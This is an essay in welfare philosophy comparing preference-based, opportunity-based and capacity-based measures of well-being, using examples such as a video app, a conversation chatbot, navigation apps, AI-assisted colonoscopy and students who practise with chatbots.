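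Fumagalli defines a paternalistic intervention as one that interferes with people's autonomy, without their explicit consent, mainly for their own good. He points out that defenders of informed preferences need not favour such interventions whenever people choose badly, because they can hold that policy has goals besides welfare. For instance, they can accept a short compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase but reject manipulative subliminal advertising. Capacity theorists can also hold that policy has goals besides welfare.

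Attfield has less room to do so, because his consequentialism gives people a duty to make more than marginal improvements in the world when they can. If closing the app every evening would improve its users' lives enough, he has a reason to support closing it. Autonomy is on his list of capacities, so he must count what people lose when someone else decides how they spend their evenings. That loss will often be enough to rule out interference, but anyone who thinks adults have a right to waste their time will want a firmer guarantee.

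Nussbaum holds that policy should secure capabilities and let people decide how to use them. For example, a town should have a library, but nobody should have to borrow a book. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, replies that putting capabilities first assumes people can make their own choices. Capability theorists agree that this priority doesn't apply to infants or to people with severe cognitive disabilities, for whom policy should aim mainly at how they actually live. Robeyns thinks the same reasons hold to some extent for everyone, because competent adults often act on impulse or habit and harm their own interests without meaning to. This could justify some modest paternalism.

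She also argues that a government that provides generous benefits with broad public support may ask citizens to maintain certain skills in return, such as reading and writing. If the app made its users unable to read well enough to hold a job, their fellow citizens would have some grounds for complaint. This argument is based on what citizens owe one another and doesn't depend on whether reading is good for the reader.

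Nussbaum's reply works well for a woman who can still read and chooses not to, but less well for Daniel, who plans to study Italian every evening and keeps watching clips until eleven. If he has partly lost the power to act on his decisions, the app will determine much of what he does even when policy leaves the choice to him. Nussbaum can say that practical reason is itself one of the capabilities that policy should secure. But people may keep some abilities only by using them, and then a government can't secure those abilities while staying neutral about whether people use them. Schools make children practise for this reason, but few people would accept compulsory evening exercises for adults.

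Robeyns mentions two ways to compensate for a lack of agency. A steward can choose on the person's behalf, or others can support her in choosing for herself. Support is clearly better for Daniel. He could set a lock that takes a day to remove, or the app could stop after each clip and let him choose whether to watch another. Both would help him do what he has already decided to do.

This fits a test that Sugden proposes in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* for policies that correct people's mistakes. He thinks those people must recognise the mistakes as their own. Most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print when renewing their insurance, so they can welcome a regulator who makes insurers display the important clauses. Sugden is doubtful about fuel-economy rules meant to protect car buyers from neglecting the cost of fuel, unless the buyers agree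 that they neglect it.

Daniel passes this test, since he would readily admit that he watches too much. The test does not help the woman who reaches for her phone whenever she tries to consider whether she minds her new habits, although she has lost more than he has. Letting officials decide who is too impaired to judge for themselves would be dangerous, because they could easily mistake tastes they dislike for damaged abilities. Officials should at least need independent evidence that an ability has declined. Rules about how the firm designs its product also intrude less on users than rules about what users may do.

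### A public standard and an ideal of the person

Governments need some standard of welfare even when they aren't interfering with anyone, such as when they choose which software to buy for schools. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls holds that free people will always disagree about how to live, and that citizens should settle basic political questions by standards they can accept from within their different outlooks. He calls such agreement an overlapping consensus. Attfield claims that flourishing includes being able to do meaningful work, but people with other outlooks, such as a monk who values only prayer or someone who regards all work as a nuisance, have no obvious reason to accept this.

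The capacity theorist can fairly answer that Rawls also relies on an ideal, one that the devout woman who distrusts doubt may not share. But Rawls asks people to accept only two powers as important for their role as citizens, whereas Attfield asks them to accept a much longer list as part of a good life, so more people will reject something on it.

Nussbaum presents her list of capabilities as something that people with different outlooks can share. Robeyns objects that its ten headings cover many separate capabilities, and that no consensus is possible on at least one of them, reproductive choice. Nussbaum has argued that her theory supports a legal right to abortion, on which people disagree deeply.

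Robeyns also questions whether a political theorist has to look for a consensus. Nussbaum sees the theorist as a mediator between citizens' views, while Robeyns prefers to see the theorist as one citizen among others, who offers the rest a doctrine they may adopt if they find it convincing. On this model, Attfield is free to argue for his whole list, and a parliament could act on it if enough voters agreed. Rawls would still object to settling questions of basic justice this way, however large the majority.

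In a lecture on well-being, Scanlon observes that the measures people use in moral argument are generally not the ones they would use to judge their own lives. Ideas about what people owe to one another shape the measures used in moral argument, and his examples are Rawls's primary goods and Sen's capability sets. One could treat a list of essential capacities the same way, as a statement of what companies must not damage in their users. The employee could then accept that no firm should weaken people's reasoning, even if he doesn't agree that better reasoning has improved his own life.

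Attfield claims more than this, because he offers the list as part of an account of flourishing. But an assessor doesn't have to claim as much in every setting. She could base compulsory rules on a few capacities that people with very different aims have reason to protect, such as the ability to reason, reconsider their aims and act on their decisions, and use the full list only for advice that people are free to ignore.

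### An app that improves one capacity and weakens another

The examples so far have mostly involved one ability at a time. Suppose Omar, who is shy, practises conversation with a chatbot. After a year he can talk easily to strangers, even without its help. But he has also fallen into the habit of asking it what to do, and now finds it hard to make up his own mind. An assessor scores each ability out of 10 and combines the scores using weights that add up to 1.

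| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 | 7 |
| Making decisions | 8 | 5 |
| Total, with weights of 0.3 for conversation and 0.7 for decisions | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Total, with weights of 0.6 for conversation and 0.4 for decisions | 5.0 | 6.2 |

The chatbot has made Omar worse off under the first pair of weights and better off under the second. If *w* is the weight on conversation, the overall change is 4*w* − 3(1 − *w*), or 7*w* − 3, so he is better off only when *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

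The result of weighting two scores equally depends on the length of each scale. With equal weights, Omar's overall score rises slightly, from 5.5 to 6.0. But if the assessor had marked decision-making out of 20, his scores for it would have been 16 and 10, and his overall score would have fallen from 9.5 to 8.5. Until we know how much improvement in conversation would make up for a given loss of judgement, giving the two scores equal weight doesn't mean treating the two abilities as equally important.

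Nussbaum would object to adding the scores at all. According to Robeyns, Nussbaum thinks that the central capabilities differ in quality and that reducing them to a single numerical scale distorts them. We do learn more from the separate scores than from the totals. But Omar still has to decide whether to keep using the chatbot, and his sister may want to know whether to recommend it to a friend.

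One alternative is to set a threshold for each capacity and check whether anyone falls below it. Poverty researchers already do something similar. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, describes Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi's analysis of a Chilean household survey, which tested whether income could identify shortfalls in health, schooling and child nutrition. Income by itself was not a statistically significant predictor of these shortfalls, so researchers who looked only at income would have missed many of them.

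A threshold helps the assessor judge Omar's case if the minimum is 4, because he starts below it in conversation and ends above it in both abilities. If the minimum is 6, he starts below it in conversation and ends below it in making decisions, so the assessor again has to decide which shortfall is worse. Thresholds can identify serious harm without exact weights, but somebody has to choose the minimum.

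Another approach is to accept an incomplete ranking. The assessor identifies the range of weights a reasonable person might use, and judges Omar better off only if he comes out ahead at every weight in that range. The chatbot has helped him if reasonable weights for conversation run from 0.5 to 0.7, but there is no overall verdict if they run from 0.3 to 0.6. Sen has long defended incomplete rankings, which avoid the false precision of a total based on arbitrary weights. But they leave many products unranked, especially those that affect six or seven capacities.

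Public deliberation could narrow the range of weights. People would have to give reasons for their weights, and might notice, for example, that someone who can't make his own decisions is easily exploited by new friends. The deliberation would ideally include both enthusiastic chatbot users and people who have never used one, and take place before nearly everyone depends on chatbots. Even then, a majority could undervalue an ability that matters a lot to a few people.

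Attfield sets out a theory of relative value in a chapter called "Priorities Among Values". He recognised that he needed such a theory once he had counted the flourishing of animals and plants as good in itself. A priority between different kinds of living thing, or between needs and luxuries, would not settle Omar's case, because both of Omar's abilities are human ones and both plausibly fall under essential capacities. Attfield's remark that people can rationally prefer autonomy to pleasure also doesn't determine how much of one good is worth a given amount of another.

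### Weights taken from preferences

Letting Omar choose the weights because it is his life may not settle whether he is better off, since his choice can change. Suppose that before using the chatbot he thought deciding for himself mattered most and would have chosen 0.3 and 0.7. Now that he has friends, he would choose 0.6 and 0.4. He is worse off by his earlier weights but better off by his present ones. The same problem arises with Paul the artist and Paul the banker.

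The problem is smaller than before, however, because changing Omar's preferences now changes only the weights given to his abilities. If both abilities had declined, no positive weights could have turned the result into a gain. A firm can still raise its score by persuading users to care most about what its product does well, but only if the product improves at least one ability. The firm therefore has less scope to influence the result than it would if the measure relied on preferences about whole lives. An assessor can reduce that scope further by reporting an improvement only when Omar's earlier and later weights both show one, though she would then reach no verdict in his case.

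She could also use the average weights of the general public. This protects the measure from a product that few people use, but not from one that nearly everybody uses.

### Counting opportunities

In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) hopes to avoid choosing between a person's preferences by measuring her opportunities. He reformulates consumer sovereignty so that it no longer requires coherent preferences. On his account, it is in a person's interest to be able to satisfy whatever preferences she has when she chooses, even if they are unstable.

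He compares this to saving for a pension. A woman of 30 doesn't know whether at 70 she will want to go on a cruise, help her children buy a house or leave her money to a home for stray dogs, but she can still see that a larger pension would be better for her. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden describes a continuing person who regards her future preferences as her own, even those she would not welcome now.

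This handles Paul's case without anyone having to decide whether the artist or the banker is right. A place at business school adds to his options, and he can turn it down if he still wants to paint. The same reasoning favours the video app as long as it only adds clips to the ways the woman can spend an evening.

Fumagalli doubts that Sugden's idea of opportunity can support a measure of welfare. One set of options clearly offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and more. But most real choices don't have this form. If the app adds a million clips and the woman's music group breaks up, she has gained some options and lost others. Counting the options would be absurd, since a million similar clips don't make up for one group of friends. It is hard to say how different the options are, or how much the differences matter, without asking what people prefer,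 which Sugden wants to avoid.

Sugden replies that he uses this comparison only for individual opportunity. For markets as a whole, he considers what groups could achieve by trading with one another, whether or not their members are willing to. Opportunity in this sense increases when two separate economies remove the barriers between them, although price changes may leave some individuals with fewer options. He thinks similar reasoning can extend to joint activities such as amateur choirs. But on that approach, the woman's music group has lost nothing, because its members could still play together if they all wanted to. The measure doesn't count the other members' loss of interest, which is what matters to her.

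More options are not always better for people. Fumagalli mentions the effort of choosing, the risk of addiction, and situations where a new option tempts everyone to act in ways that leave them all worse off. People also limit their own options on purpose. Sugden accepts that some people would choose outside constraints to resist harmful and addictive products, but regards such cases as exceptional. Fumagalli thinks they are common, and the experiment on digital addiction provides some support for his view, since some participants used limits on their own screen time.

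Sugden and Attfield disagree most sharply about autonomy. For Sugden, autonomy is a person's subjective sense of being in control of what she does, and she need not stand back and approve of her preferences. He declines to base the value of liberty on self-creation. *Taking psychology seriously* argues that even autonomy in Sugden's sense requires "agentic capabilities" as well as opportunities. *Neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* adds, following Sen, that how people come to choose also matters if they are to be authors of their own lives. A designer can also supply a sense of control, and Daniel may feel fully in control each time he taps on another clip.

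Replying to his critics, Sugden considers a small town where a hypermarket opens. Some residents fear what it will do to their preferences but can't resist its prices. Its customers' new habits may then spread to other residents, without any choice on their part, and reduce their sense of agency. Sugden concedes that his book says relatively little about the first effect and does not consider the second. The same two effects cause the most concern about the video app.

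Fumagalli concludes that opportunities are no better a foundation for welfare economics than informed preferences. His criticism is also relevant to the weighting problem, because when neither of two sets of options contains the other, anyone comparing them has to decide which differences matter. Capacity theorists have to make such judgements when they compare Omar's two abilities, and Sugden can avoid them only by leaving most such sets uncompared.

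## Technology also changes capacities

Omar's chatbot made him better at conversation and worse at making decisions, so his abilities were no more fixed than the tastes of the woman with the video app. This is awkward for capacity theorists, because much of their measure's appeal was that it seemed stable while people's preferences changed. Tools have always changed what people can do. A pocket calculator lets its owner divide large numbers quickly, but may leave her unable to do it on paper.

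A capacity-based measure should give a different result when technology changes a person's capacities, so the simplest form of the objection fails. A problem arises when a product also changes the standard used to assess the person, as the video app does to a measure that relies on present preferences. By contrast, if an app weakens someone's reasoning, reasoning stays on Attfield's list and the user scores lower. The objection is therefore serious only if technology can also change which capacities belong on the list.

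### A driver and his navigation app

A driver who can no longer cross his own city without satellite navigation can "find his way" in one sense but not in another. Like nearly everyone, he was born with the potential to learn his way around. He later developed that ability, then lost it through disuse. He can now find villages he could never have found before, but only while his phone works.

| | Attfield's essential capacities | The capability approach |
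|---|---|---|
| Inherited potential | Necessary, but not enough for flourishing | Doesn't count until he can use it |
| Developed ability | Counts, if it belongs to an essential capacity | Counts, if he has reason to value finding his own way |
| Power with the phone | Counts only if the phone helps him exercise a capacity of his own | Counts while he has real access to it |

Attfield's theory requires people to develop their capacities to the point where they can exercise them. People can use some equipment and still meet this requirement. Glasses, for example, help a man exercise his capacity to see, because he still does the seeing himself. The navigation app is different because it works out the route and the driver follows instructions. Some cases fall in between, such as when a driver studies the map on his phone and then chooses his own route.

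In Sen's example, a bicycle adds to what its owner can do, and the phone should count in the same way. If the relevant capability is getting to places, the driver has gained a good deal. A capability theorist can add that his new ability is less secure than his old one, because it depends on a battery and on a company that may raise its prices. But if the relevant capability is finding his own way, he has lost it, and Sen would leave the question of how much that matters to public discussion.

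### Doctors after routine use of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in about the three months afterwards.

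Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, not significantly different from the original rate.

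The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the total number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The rate fell furthest in the centres where it had been highest, which could happen if their earlier results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study and calls it an early signal.

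A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Over the three periods, this was 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent for the seven less experienced ones. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. However, the trial could have missed a loss among the less experienced doctors, because some of them did very few examinations in the last period and they would probably have improved over the two years of the trial anyway.

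The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors no longer have the software. In that case, the Polish doctors may have been less watchful but kept their skills. Attfield, who counts abilities, would then find little loss, even though the missed adenomas would be just as bad for the patients.

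van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose another reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may turn their attention to something else, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The letter argues that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. It recommends regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed the study to generate hypotheses and not to settle the matter.

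Tools may also help people acquire a skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI detection got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied people who, unlike the doctors, were still learning a skill. They ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without help.

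The groups differed only in how they practised. One had just their notes and textbooks. Another could also use a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT. A third could use a version that had teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Compared with the group without AI, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems but 17 per cent lower in the exam. The group with hints scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, the version of the study published in 2025, gives the same main figures.

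The exam was hard, and pupils without AI averaged 32 marks out of 100, so the 17 per cent drop among those who had used the ordinary chatbot was about five marks. The chatbot gave correct answers only about half the time, but its errors of logic on a practice problem did not make pupils significantly worse at the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils were mostly copying answers rather than learning wrong methods. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

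This is good evidence that the chatbot hindered learning, but it comes from a single school, and the exam came right after the practice. It doesn't show that the pupils lost an ability they already had, or that they couldn't catch up later.

Another experiment had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Those who were free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. They were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Students who mainly asked the AI to explain ideas kept their gains in the test. Those who had it do the work wrote better essays at first, but lost this advantage when they had to write alone. The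 students chose how to use the AI, so these two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

The experiments tested different skills in different people, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a chatbot's effect depends heavily on whether the learner still does the thinking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts current AI systems with a mentor, who puts the other person's growth ahead of immediate results.

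### When nearly everyone loses a capacity

None of this undermines Attfield's list, since a species whose members were bad at spotting adenomas would still be human. The case is harder when technology removes a capacity that does seem essential. Suppose phone assistants become so good that, after three generations, hardly anyone can think through a decision alone. People still hold jobs, raise families and vote, but an assistant advises them at every step.

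Under Attfield's 1995 definition, a capacity is essential when the species would lose its current identity if most members lacked it. If most people could no longer think through a decision alone and we would still call them human, that capacity was never essential, and the measure gives us no reason to regret its loss. If we would no longer call them human, the capacity was essential, but the people who lack it don't belong to the kind whose flourishing requires it, so we can't fault them by a human standard any more than we can fault a gazelle for being unable to read.

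The second answer has the particularly odd consequence that a harm can disappear by becoming more common. If 40 people in every 100 lack the capacity, the species keeps its identity and those 40 are worse off. Once 60 lack it, the species has changed and the human standard no longer applies to any of them, so they no longer count as worse off for lacking it.

Attfield's word "current" partly avoids this problem. An assessor today can take human beings as they are now and say that their descendants will lack something that belongs to human flourishing. But an assessor three generations from now could apply the same definition to the people around her and get a shorter list of what flourishing includes. The two assessors would disagree in the same way as Paul the artist and Paul the banker.

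### Potential, loss and general abilities

A defender of Attfield can reply that the assistants have not taken a capacity away from the species. Attfield describes capacities as potentials, and a baby born in that society could still learn to make decisions if somebody taught her. The species therefore keeps its identity, and human standards still apply. The adults fall short of those standards because flourishing requires the developed ability as well as the potential. This answers the dilemma for most real products, since phones and chatbots don't alter what people inherit.

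If capacities are potentials, one of Attfield's other arguments is harder to sustain. He told White that nobody had the capacity to eat hamburgers before hamburgers existed. But people in the Stone Age surely had the potential to eat one, so on this view his answer fails, and he has to rely on his distinction between generic and specific capacities.

One could also say that losing an ability harms the people who had it, whatever happens to the species. This would explain the harm to the driver, and to the Polish doctors if their decline was real. Attfield writes that the loss or deprivation of essential capacities is a harm, but his reason is that flourishing requires most of them, so his argument doesn't apply to a capacity that fails his test. We might instead say that the loss harmed the driver because he was proud of knowing his city. But then the harm depends on what he used to care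 about, and we again have to choose between earlier and later preferences.

A comparison with the past also doesn't cover people who never had the ability, such as the great-grandchildren of the first assistant users. In a useful reply to Kaufman, Attfield says that leaving a capacity undeveloped stunts its owner, and that this is true of living things in general, even those without conscious life. A child whom nobody teaches to decide for herself is harmed in this way, even though she has lost nothing. But we can call her stunted only if she had the potential to decide for herself, so this argument depends on the previous reply about potential.

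The remaining reply is that generic capacities usually survive the loss of specific ones. People who can't do long division can still reason, and a doctor who relies on software to spot polyps can still see. This is often true, so assessors should be slow to treat every forgotten skill as a loss of welfare.

It is less reassuring when one product takes over many skills. Bastani and colleagues point out that ChatGPT covers a much broader range of intellectual work than a calculator does. Suppose the driver's phone chooses his routes, and later writes his letters, plans his week and tells him how to answer his daughter's questions. At each step, he loses one specific skill and his practical reasoning seems intact. But practical reasoning requires being able to do some things of this kind, and eventually there may be few he can still do. An assessor who tested only one skill at a time could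 miss the overall decline.

### Engineered organisms

The reply about potential no longer works if a technology changes what people inherit. Attfield considers genetically engineered organisms in his 1995 response to Kaufman, where he is defending the interests of living things in general. He does not discuss engineered people. He says that a creature with a partly modified nature can still flourish, though not entirely as others of its "kind or former kind" do. He compares it to a cultivated apple tree, which flourishes in something like the way a crab apple does.

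Attfield bases an organism's interests on its nature and not on how it came to exist, so engineered creatures can benefit and suffer harm. The same should hold for people changed so much that we no longer called them human. The second half of the dilemma is therefore less alarming, because such people would still have a good of their own.

Suppose a breeder produces hens with no ability or urge to walk, so that they suit small cages. The hens are badly off by the standard of their former kind, but they may be doing very well by the standard of their new nature. On the second standard, the breeder has improved their score by changing the hens instead of the cages. Attfield's phrase "kind or former kind" allows either comparison, so it does not tell us which standard to use. The example of the apple tree does not settle the question, since few gardeners think that a cultivated apple is worse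 off than a crab apple.

Attfield also notes that engineered organisms behave partly in line with their designers' purposes, and that some of their interests may not be independent of other creatures' interests. This is a reason to distrust the hens' new standard, much as we distrust tastes that a company has formed for its own benefit. But the breeder's motives don't show that the hens are worse off, since a well-meaning breeder could have produced the same birds.

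### Detecting a loss without asking

Capacity-based measures still have an advantage over preference-based ones in ordinary cases, where a product changes what people can do but not what they inherit. An assessor can discover that a person's ability has declined without asking whether she minds. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas, and Bastani and colleagues marked exam papers. The pupils believed they had learned as much as anyone else, but this made no difference to their marks. There is no similar test for whether the woman with the video app should prefer books to clips.

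The assessor needs something to compare the result with, such as a record from before the product arrived or a group of people who don't use it. Both become hard to find once everyone has adopted the product, so she has to start early.

The assessor also has to decide what to test and why a lower score would matter. A doctor's lower adenoma detection rate matters mainly because of the patients, who would be served just as well by a machine that found every growth. The rate doesn't show whether the doctor's own life goes worse because she sees less. Similarly, the driver may fail every test of finding his way and not mind. If the assessor thinks he has lost something of value, she needs a theory of welfare that explains why without depending on his agreement.
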